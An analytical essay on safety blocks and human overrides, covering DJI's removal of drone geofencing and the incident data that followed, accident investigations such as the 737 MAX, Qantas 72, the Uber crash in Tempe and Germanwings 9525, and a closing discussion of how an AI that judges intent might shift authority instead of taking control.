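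EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the change should spare manufacturers two separate assessments of one product, but that its effect on safety depends on the requirements the Commission writes. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the change concerning, because AI now performs more of the functions that mechanical guards or people used to perform. The law requires the Commission to keep protection consistent with the AI Act, so the objection is stronger for the period before the new requirements exist. From January 2027 until they apply, which could take until August 2028, assessors will have the Machinery Regulation's general safety rules and any suitable standards written for the AI Act.

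## Drone geofencing: what happened when the block was removed

For about a decade, the drone maker DJI used a geofence, a boundary drawn in software, to stop its drones from flying in places such as airports and prisons. From 2024, it permanently replaced the block with warnings, one region at a time. The change should help to show what the block had been preventing. Incident counts show no clear jump that the removal explains, but they are too crude to rule out a moderate one.

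### How a geofence decides

DJI's geofence worked in four steps:

1. A satellite receiver on the drone fixed its position.
2. Software compared that position with a stored database of zones.
3. Inside a no-fly zone, the drone would not take off. If it approached one in flight, it stopped at the boundary.
4. A pilot with a reason to fly there could apply to DJI, whose staff reviewed the application and issued an unlocking licence, a form of advance authorisation.

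The decision to block needed no machine learning. It depended on the drone's location and not on the purpose of the flight, so the geofence blocked a police team looking for a missing child just as it blocked a tourist filming planes.

Sensing and timing are easier for a geofence than for a car or a gun lock. A drone that flies at 15 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² stops within 22.5 metres. A satellite fix is normally accurate to a few metres, while an airport zone can be kilometres across. There is no deadline for deciding whether to block a takeoff. Most mistakes therefore come from the map, or from delays in granting permission.

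A drone's geofencing map can be out of date. In January 2015, after a drone crashed on the White House grounds, DJI released an update that covered Washington and more than 10,000 airports. Fortune (2015) reported that owners of most models did not have to install it.

### Why DJI stopped blocking

Pilots in DJI's former no-fly zones now get a warning in the app and can fly on. The change began in January 2024 in ten countries, including Germany, France, Switzerland and the UK, according to DJI (2024). It reached the United States on January 13, 2025, and DJI (2025) scheduled the last EU countries for the same month. DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025) reported that the rest of the world followed from November 17, 2025, and that DJI planned to retire the unlock service in early 2026.

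DJI removed the block mainly because it delayed approved flights. American pilots can get instant approval to fly near many airports through an automated system called LAANC, but they still had to wait for a DJI employee to unlock the drone. DroneDJ puts the wait at hours or days. DJI called the delay unacceptable for public safety agencies doing lifesaving work, but did not say how many rescues it had held up.

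DJI processed more than a million unlock requests in 2024, nearly two a minute, according to Mexico Business News' *Drones Cause Two-Thirds of 2024 Near-Misses at US Airports*. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, said the number was becoming "really hard to handle". Dropping the zones also saves DJI some staffing costs, as The Verge's *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying* noted. The total doesn't separate pilots who had official permission from those who only wanted it, so it can't be used to work out how many of the blocks were false.

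Another reason was that DJI's airport zones, which it had drawn from an international aerodrome standard, did not always match the FAA's official boundaries. The geofence therefore blocked some pilots from flying where the law allowed it.

Both problems were real, but neither required DJI to stop blocking flights. It could have adopted the official map and kept the block. It could also have let a LAANC approval unlock the drone automatically, which would have ended the wait for many authorised pilots while still blocking everyone else. Automatic unlocking would have needed cooperation from regulators in every country, and DJI would still have had to handle emergency flights outside such systems. DJI also argued that the operator, not the manufacturer, is responsible for where a drone flies, which would justify removing the block even if it worked perfectly.

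### The collision over Los Angeles

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised DJI's decision to stop blocking US flights. In posts quoted in Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025), he said there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed to aviation safety, and he worried most about pilots who don't know the airspace rules.

On January 9, 2025, four days before the change, a DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft. Peter Akemann had launched the drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at damage from the Palisades fire. A temporary flight restriction banned drones from the area. He flew it at least 2,500 metres and lost sight of it. The drone struck a Super Scooper, a water-dropping plane with two crew on board, and made a hole about 3 by 6 inches in the left wing. The plane landed safely, but repairs took it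 out of service and cost at least $65,169, according to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025).

DJI's American geofence was still operating on the day of the collision, although the collision is sometimes cited against the company's decision to remove it. The geofence applied to lightweight models like this one, and it covered wildfires. So either it didn't recognise the new zone or something had disabled it.

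An out-of-date map is a plausible explanation for the failure. According to a DroneXL article quoted in Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights over Airports*, a drone had to be online before a flight to receive and enforce a new temporary restriction. The Justice Department didn't mention in its account whether Akemann's drone had been online. If it hadn't, a warning based on the same data would have failed too. DJI could have blocked take-off for any drone without a recent update, but this would have grounded search teams' drones in places with no signal.

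The collision is better evidence against Remote ID, DJI's proposed substitute. DJI argues that this radio signal, which works like a number plate, now lets the authorities enforce the rules. But pilots can switch it off on drones under 250 grams, and Engadget reported that the FBI expected to need other investigative methods to find the pilot. Even when it's on, Remote ID usually helps police find the pilot only after the flight, so it may deter reckless pilots but doesn't stop someone who has never heard of the restriction.

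The US Forest Service recorded 218 drone sightings over wildfires in 2025, compared with 125 in the previous seven years combined. Of the 2025 sightings, 184 were at the Los Angeles fires, according to *Record Drone Sightings Forced Wildfire Airspace Shutdowns Last Year* (2026). Those fires burned both before and after the block was removed on January 13, so a daily count might show whether flights increased after the removal, which the yearly total can't show.

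### Did incidents rise in Europe?

In January 2025, DJI said that the European change had produced "no evidence of increased risk". Three of the first countries where DJI removed the block publish counts that can be used to test this claim.

The Swiss regulator, FOCA, reported 65 conflicts between drones and aircraft for 2023 in *Airborne conflicts with drones* and 68 for 2024 in the next edition (2025). For Germany, Aussiedlerbote reported the air traffic controllers' count for most of 2023, and DFS's *Air traffic in Germany 2025* (2025) has the figures for the later years. PoliticsHome (2025) obtained the British airport figures through a freedom of information request, and DroneXL (2026) reported the regulator's count of air ambulance flights that drones disrupted.

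| Incidents | 2023, with the block | 2024, with warnings | 2025, with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland: conflicts with aircraft | 65 | 68 | More, amid a rise in all reports |
| Germany: disruptions to air traffic | 147 by the end of November | 161 | 225 |
| UK: incursions at airports | 43 | 70 | 83 by October 9 |
| UK: air ambulance flights disrupted | 8 | 6 | 9 |

The Swiss figures are the most favourable to DJI. Conflicts barely changed in 2024, from 65 to 68, while the number of registered pilots rose from 67,838 to 94,403, so conflicts per registered pilot fell by about a quarter. But not all registered pilots fly, and the conflict counts are small. If incidents occur independently, the counts are compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of almost half in the underlying number of conflicts. Conflicts rose in 2025, but FOCA's *Summary ASR 2025* reports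 about 17% more incidents of all kinds and attributes the long-term growth in reporting mainly to a better reporting culture.

Drone disruptions in Germany stayed close to the 2018 and 2022 totals (158 and 152) in 2024, then rose by 40% in 2025. If removing the block had let large numbers of careless pilots into airport zones, the rise should have started in 2024. DFS points out that federal police units received drone detection systems in 2025, which could explain part of the increase. The removal may still have had a delayed effect, because pilots had to refresh their apps to get the change and some may have taken months to notice it.

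The rise continued into 2026, with 108 disruptions from January to April, up from 47 in the same months of 2025, according to osna.fm's *Drone Attacks Double at German Airports, Prompting Call for Stronger Airspace Security*. By then European governments suspected that hostile states were behind some of the flights. A geofence would have done little to stop a state's own operators, who can build or modify a drone to ignore it.

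Reported drone incursions at British airports rose by 63% in the first year after DJI ended geofencing, and chance alone would produce a change that large only about one time in 100. But The Day After AI's *DJI Ends Geofencing*, a blog post drawing on The Verge's interview, suggests that compulsory no-fly zones remained around UK airports. If that is right, the airports never lost their block, and something else caused the rise. The air ambulance figures are too small to show whether removing the block had an effect.

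Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, has better data because its antennas detect drones directly instead of relying on witnesses. It counted how often a drone and a crewed aircraft came within one nautical mile (1.85 km) of each other over certain European cities, and the total rose from 1,743 in 2023 to 3,833 in 2024. But Eurocontrol had installed more antennas, and the proportion of drone flights with an encounter stayed relatively stable, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Recorded encounters between drones, piloted aircraft in European cities “doubled in 2024”*. This only partly supports DJI, because many of the encounters involved low-flying helicopters, which can meet a drone far from any zone that DJI used to block.

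DJI's statement therefore accurately describes the weak data, but it is poor evidence that the change was safe. Even a small effect would matter, since drone incidents cost German aviation at least about €60 million in 2025, according to a German Aerospace Center estimate in Silicon Saxony's *DLR* (2026).

### The American counts

The FAA received 327 reports of drones near airports in the first quarter of 2024 and 411 in the first quarter of 2025, when the block ended, according to The Debrief. Removing the block may not have caused the increase. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) reported that the count fell to 320 in the first quarter of 2026, although the block had not returned. The 2025 figure also followed weeks of public alarm about mysterious drones over New Jersey, which probably made people more likely to report lights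 in the sky.

Reports rise every summer, so comparing one quarter with the next is misleading. The near doubling in Magill's headline, from 320 to 601 reports, is mostly seasonal, since the second quarter of 2025 had 617.

Many reported drone sightings may not involve drones. In June 2026 the crew of a United Airlines flight reported a possible drone near Newark, and the FAA found no evidence of one. Three days later a JetBlue pilot approaching New York reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet, but inspectors found no damage to the plane.

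Crop-spraying pilots are a useful comparison because they work mainly over farmland, where DJI had few reasons to block flights. The share of operators reporting an unsafe encounter with a drone rose from 11% in 2023 to 16% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season* (2026). The rise before DJI removed the block in the United States was at least as large as the rise after, which suggests that growing drone use would have increased encounters anyway.

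A better test would compare places. Let *I* be the number of DJI flights that antennas detect inside the former no-fly zones, and *O* the number just outside them. The effect of removing the block is then roughly

(*I*_after / *I*_before) / (*O*_after / *O*_before).

Suppose flights inside the zones rise from 100 to 180 while flights outside rise from 1,000 to 1,200. The ratio is 1.8/1.2, or 1.5, so there are 50% more flights inside than general growth would explain. Counting only flights detected by antennas that were in place throughout would keep better detection from distorting the result. Researchers could repeat the calculation for makers that never had a geofence, to check whether hostile flights or a change in the law had affected the same zones. Eurocontrol's antennas already distinguish drone models. DJI could also publish how often pilots see the new warning and take off anyway,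 if its app records this.

### Rules that require a block

Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill in 2015 to require geofencing in every drone sold in the United States, but it stalled (Leswing, 2015). After DJI dropped its block, experts again urged the FAA to consider requiring all manufacturers to keep their drones away from airports (The Independent, 2025). Such a rule would prevent pilots from avoiding the block by buying another brand.

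DJI defended its decision by writing that regulators had not chosen to mandate geofencing. That is true of the United States and the European Union. European rules require manufacturers to let users download and display the official zones, but the operator is responsible for having the latest data, and the drone does not have to block entry. China, however, has required an electronic fence on small civil drones since June 2024, under safety standard GB 42590-2023.

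The European Commission has begun to reconsider this. In its *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (February 2026), it promises to assess the technical conditions for geofencing that could keep "compliant drones" from unintentionally entering sensitive areas. It also promises non-binding guidelines on geofencing around critical infrastructure. Neither promise commits the EU to a compulsory block. The plan does include work on better digital maps of restricted zones, which would address one of DJI's reasons for removing its block.

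A separate set of legal changes, the Drone Security Package, does contain a block. The Commission aimed to propose it by the third quarter of 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace, and in June the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, discussed an early draft with industry. Drones with Remote ID would not take off until the pilot had entered a valid operator registration number. The block would not check whether the drone was in a forbidden place. The registration and Remote ID requirements would extend to drones above 100 grams. DroneXL (2026) reported that the first changes could take effect from mid-2028 and that the framework would not be fully operational before 2031.

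DroneXL objects that airport closures in late 2025 gave the proposals their momentum, and that a hostile operator will never enter a valid number. The same objection applies to any geofence that a skilled operator can remove. But most encounters Eurocontrol recorded involved drones under 250 grams, mainly DJI's Mini series, which hobbyists tend to fly. Many of those pilots probably never meant to endanger an aircraft, and a block could stop them.

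## Accident investigations: when a block caused harm, and when one was missing

Counts of drone sightings couldn't show what DJI's geofence had prevented. Accident investigations cover far fewer events, but investigators can often work out what a machine measured, what it did in response and how many seconds anyone had to correct it. Uber's test car probably used machine learning to classify objects, while the other systems below followed fixed rules.

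### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled with its nose high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, neared the point where the wing would stall.

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a sensor that read 21 degrees too high. MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, responded as if the plane were close to stalling and lowered the nose. The pilots raised it and MCAS lowered it again more than 20 times, until the jet hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar false reading on March 10, 2019. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, according to Albright (2019), a pilot who writes about accidents.

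The Lion Air plane had a second sensor that worked. Indonesia's final report, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), lists reliance on a single sensor as one of nine contributing factors. Code7700, Albright's website, explains that the plane's two flight computers took turns controlling its pitch. Each computer had access to the other's data, but Boeing's design did not let it use that data.

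According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing assumed, in line with official guidance, that pilots would react within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer. They also faced a vibrating control column and false speed and altitude warnings, all caused by the same bad sensor. A committee of the US House of Representatives later reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator.

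The pilots had final authority, because two cockpit switches cut power to the motor that MCAS used. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) describes the crew as unable to override the system, but a different crew had done so in the same aircraft a day earlier. Anchorage Daily News (2019) credits a third pilot, who was riding in the cockpit, with helping them. Boeing had not told airlines or pilots that MCAS existed, so each crew had to diagnose the fault before they could know which switches to use. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but by then the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that would have raised the nose.

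Boeing had also disabled a more natural override. On a 737, pulling back on the control column normally stops automatic nose-down movements of the tail. It didn't stop MCAS, which was meant to operate while the pilot was pulling back.

American regulators let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the MCAS software. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and it can't push the nose down harder than a pilot can counter by pulling back on the column.

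### Three sensors and a gap in the timing

An Airbus A330 has three units that measure angle of attack and other flight data. On October 7, 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of them began sending data with false spikes. Two minutes later, the flight computers responded to a false angle-of-attack reading by pitching the aircraft down, which injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers (ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the official Australian report).

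The computers on Qantas flight QF72 compared readings from the three units. When one reading jumped away from the others, they kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then checked again. A second spike that arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ran out could get past this check. QF72 was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours, according to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011).

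No override could have prevented the injuries, because the computers' stall protection takes priority over the pilot's stick and the false command lasted less than two seconds. FlightGlobal reports that this was long enough to throw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. The crew recovered the aircraft within seconds, and did so again after a weaker pitch-down nearly three minutes later.

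Investigators never found out what caused the data spikes, but Airbus redesigned the algorithm to reject them whatever their source.

### The pause before braking in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at about 44 mph in Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, which was ample time to stop.

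Uber's software never classified the woman walking steadily across the road as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it treated her as a series of new objects, most of them stationary or travelling along the next lane.

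The software recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to then pause for one second, a feature called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause the car checked the hazard, and the human operator was supposed to take over, though the car did not alert her. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that would avoid the collision completely, which was impossible with 0.2 seconds left. It instead sounded an alert and began to slow gently, and it hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

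The report's figures show that the pause greatly reduced how much the car could slow down before impact. Local police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. If it had braked immediately from 43 mph, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, and it was about 22 metres away when it recognised the emergency. Braking force takes a fraction of a second to build up, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed. After the pause, full braking could have reduced the impact speed only to about 36 mph.

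The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies feared that the two radars would interfere, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them, mostly by slowing enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse.

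The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who could override the system at any time and had completed the same route 73 times. She looked towards where she kept her phone 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It also treated such distraction as a typical effect of working with automation that rarely needs help.

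Uber's worry about false braking was reasonable. In the previous 18 months, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. But Uber relied on a bored human to step in during the pause. After the crash, it changed the software to keep an object's history when the object's label changes, and to brake fully even when that would only soften an impact. It also began leaving Volvo's automatic braking on.

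### Did automatic braking stop the Berlin truck?

On December 19, 2016, Anis Amri shot a truck driver in Berlin, took his truck and drove it into a Christmas market. Nine days later, German media reported that the truck's emergency braking system had stopped it after 70 to 80 metres (DW, *Automatic brakes stopped Berlin truck*, 2016). The Belgian broadcaster BRF reported that a spokeswoman for the federal prosecutors confirmed this and said the braking had prevented even worse consequences. The manufacturer, Scania, confirmed that the truck had the system.

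Later official testimony was more cautious. The prosecutor Thomas Beck told a hearing in Berlin's parliament that the truck had entered the market at about 49 km/h and stopped after 60 to 80 metres (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll*, 2017). He did not say what had stopped it, and he was still waiting for the written technical report. He said the driver's body showed no sign of a struggle, which counts against an early theory that the dying driver had intervened. *Der Anschlag am Berliner Breitscheidplatz* (Ullrich, 2021), an article on the federal parliament's inquiry, again credits the brakes.

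The claim is probably true, but the brakes acted late. A truck braking at 5 m/s² from 49 km/h stops in about 19 metres, so this one either travelled at least 40 metres through the market before braking hard or braked gently. The European rule requiring the system aimed to reduce rear-end collisions, and systems of that generation did not have to recognise pedestrians. Media reports suggest that the truck's system reacted to an impact. By then Amri had hit many people. Eleven died, in addition to the truck's original driver.

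The driver could override the system, as in a car, but Amri may not have known how. The most visible change afterwards was the barriers that German cities put around their Christmas markets.

### The cockpit door on Germanwings flight 9525

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that intruders can't break down. On the Airbus A320, a crew member outside can ask to enter with a keypad. In case both pilots have collapsed, an emergency code opens the door after a short delay. The designers assumed the threat would be outside the cockpit, so anyone inside can flip a switch that rejects the code for at least five minutes, in case a hijacker has forced a flight attendant to reveal it.

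On March 24, 2015, co-pilot Andreas Lubitz deliberately crashed a passenger plane while he was alone in the cockpit. The captain left at 9:30:24, and 29 seconds later Lubitz changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The timeline in *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016), by the French investigation agency BEA, shows someone requesting entry to the cockpit at 9:34:31 and knocking from 9:35:32. The plane hit a mountain at 9:41, killing all 150 people on board.

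The captain had more than six minutes at the door, so speed was not the problem. The lock worked as designed, but the design gave the wrong person final control over the door. The investigators' eleven recommendations focused on pilots' mental health, medical confidentiality and support for pilots (FLYING's *Germanwings Final Report Released*). They did not recommend a weaker door, which would have helped hijackers. Within days of the crash, Europe's aviation safety agency advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times, but it relaxed the advice the next year.

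The automatic brakes that cut short the Berlin truck attack were required by a rule meant to prevent traffic accidents. They responded to a physical danger that was the same whoever was driving. The cockpit door on the Germanwings flight was required by a rule meant to prevent attacks, but it protected one. Its lock relied on a person's location as a sign of their intent, which fails whenever the attacker is on the trusted side.

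### What investigators can't count

Case reports are good at showing how accidents happen. Nobody would have found the 1.2-second gap or Uber's discarded tracking history in accident statistics, and engineers could correct both after a single event.

Accident investigations provide little evidence about how often these failures happen. Qantas 72 is unusually informative because investigators knew how many hours the aircraft had flown, but one event in 28 million hours is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one in 5 million and one in 1.1 billion hours. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but one death in 50,000 trips would be a misleading rate, since that route was singled out only because someone died there.

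Investigators also rarely examine the harm that a system prevents. Uber's pause may have prevented hundreds of needless swerves, but these left no wreck to investigate. Investigators also can't rerun an attack without automatic braking to compare the results. The Independent contrasted the Berlin attack with the one in Nice five months earlier, where an older lorry without automatic braking killed 86 people. The difference in death tolls doesn't show how many lives the brakes saved, because the crowds, the roads and the length of the attacks also differed. Measuring that requires fleet-wide statistics like those on rear-end crashes.

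### Comparing the remedies

After accidents like these, engineers usually consider comparing readings from more sensors, limiting what the machine can do, or making it easier to overrule. Each would have helped in some of the cases and failed in others.

| Case | Cross-checked sensors | Limited authority | Easy override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Would have exposed the fault | Would have kept the plane controllable | Switches existed, but pilots knew nothing of MCAS |
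| Qantas 72 | In place, with a gap in the timing | A weaker command would have hurt fewer people | Too slow to help |
| Uber, Tempe | In place, but the software discarded its history | In place, and prevented hard braking | In place, but the operator was looking down |
| Berlin truck | No help, as the danger was real | Would have weakened a useful block | Could have helped the attacker |
| Germanwings | No help, as nothing was faulty | A lock that the captain could open might have saved the plane | The switch inside kept the captain out |

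Cross-checking two sensors works well for MCAS because switching MCAS off is nearly always safe. A disagreement between two sensors shows that one is wrong but not which one, so the machine needs a harmless fallback. A third sensor makes it possible to identify the faulty one, as in industrial plants, although the comparison can also fail, as on Qantas 72.

A limit on a system's authority has to cover the total effect of its actions. Each push by MCAS was limited, but it could push again after every correction. Limits can also cause harm when the danger is real. Uber's cap on braking was part of the reason its car didn't try to stop.

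### Whether an easy override helps attackers

An override that takes only a second to use, like the one on fighter jets' ground-avoidance system, also lets a pilot crash on purpose. After a man killed ten people with a van in Toronto in 2018, University of Waterloo's *Toronto van attack* (2018) discussed whether automatic brakes could prevent such attacks. They would be unreliable protection because drivers can usually override them by pressing the accelerator. Attackers can also exploit exceptions made for good reasons. In Magdeburg in December 2024, an attacker reached a Christmas market through a gap left in the barriers for emergency vehicles, and killed six people.

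Defenders of the override reply that sensors fail far more often than drivers try to kill people. The people on the two 737 MAX flights died because the pilots could not stop an automated system that was responding to false sensor data. Attackers can also choose an older vehicle or disable the automatic brakes beforehand, so removing the override would stop fewer of them than it seems.

Whether drivers should be able to override automatic brakes depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose trucks brake by mistake in dangerous places 1,000 times a year, and the driver's override prevents a death in 1% of those cases. The override then saves ten lives a year. Suppose also that brakes nobody could override would save 20 lives in each truck attack. With one attack every five years, those brakes would save an average of four lives a year, fewer than the override does. With one attack a year, they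 would save 20, and the argument for the override would fail.

Designers can set different override rules for different situations. At motorway speed, false braking can cause a pile-up, and the driver should be able to cancel it. At 20 km/h with people directly ahead, false braking does little harm, so it could be reasonable to prevent a truck driver from overriding the brakes. In July 2024 Germany's upper house dealt with a ban on switching off emergency braking in trucks and buses. Ministerium für Inneres und Sport Sachsen-Anhalt's *Innenministerin zum Abschaltverbot von Notbremsassistenten für LKW und Busse im Bundesrat* (2024) illustrated the problem with a truck that had apparently driven into a motorway accident site without braking. Such a ban could still let drivers override the brakes momentarily, since that differs from switching the system off.

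### If the monitor had to judge intent

None of these systems inferred anyone's intent, and some of the remedies above would not work for an AI that did. A second sensor can independently check the angle of attack because the angle has a true value, but a second camera would only record the same ambiguous posture. An easy override would defeat the AI's purpose, as it would a gun lock's. Without one, an innocent person whom the AI misjudged would be in the position of the Lion Air pilots, whose system repeated its mistake after every correction.

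A system on board the truck or the plane would also have lacked most of the evidence of intent. Beck's account of Amri's plans relied on phone location records, messages to a contact in Islamic State and a video recorded weeks earlier. Lubitz had briefly selected an altitude of 100 feet several times on the previous flight, but air traffic control had already cleared that plane to descend, so the descent looked normal. An AI might have flagged those selections as odd, but it would have needed much more evidence to justify taking the controls from a pilot.

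In both cases a simpler check might have helped more. An autopilot could reject a target altitude below the mountains ahead, whatever the pilot's reasons, though a determined pilot could still fly down by hand. A truck could require its registered driver to log in. Amri drove for almost half an hour between the shooting and the attack, which was plenty of time to check the driver's identity.

If engineers do use AI to judge intent, they could let it change who has authority instead of what the aircraft does. For example, an AI that classified a descent as suspicious could cancel the cockpit's power to reject the emergency door code, so that a locked-out captain could get in. If the AI was wrong, the door would still open only to someone who knew the code. That is much less dangerous than wrongly putting the aircraft into a dive, though a hijacker who had forced the code from the crew could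 exploit the mistake.
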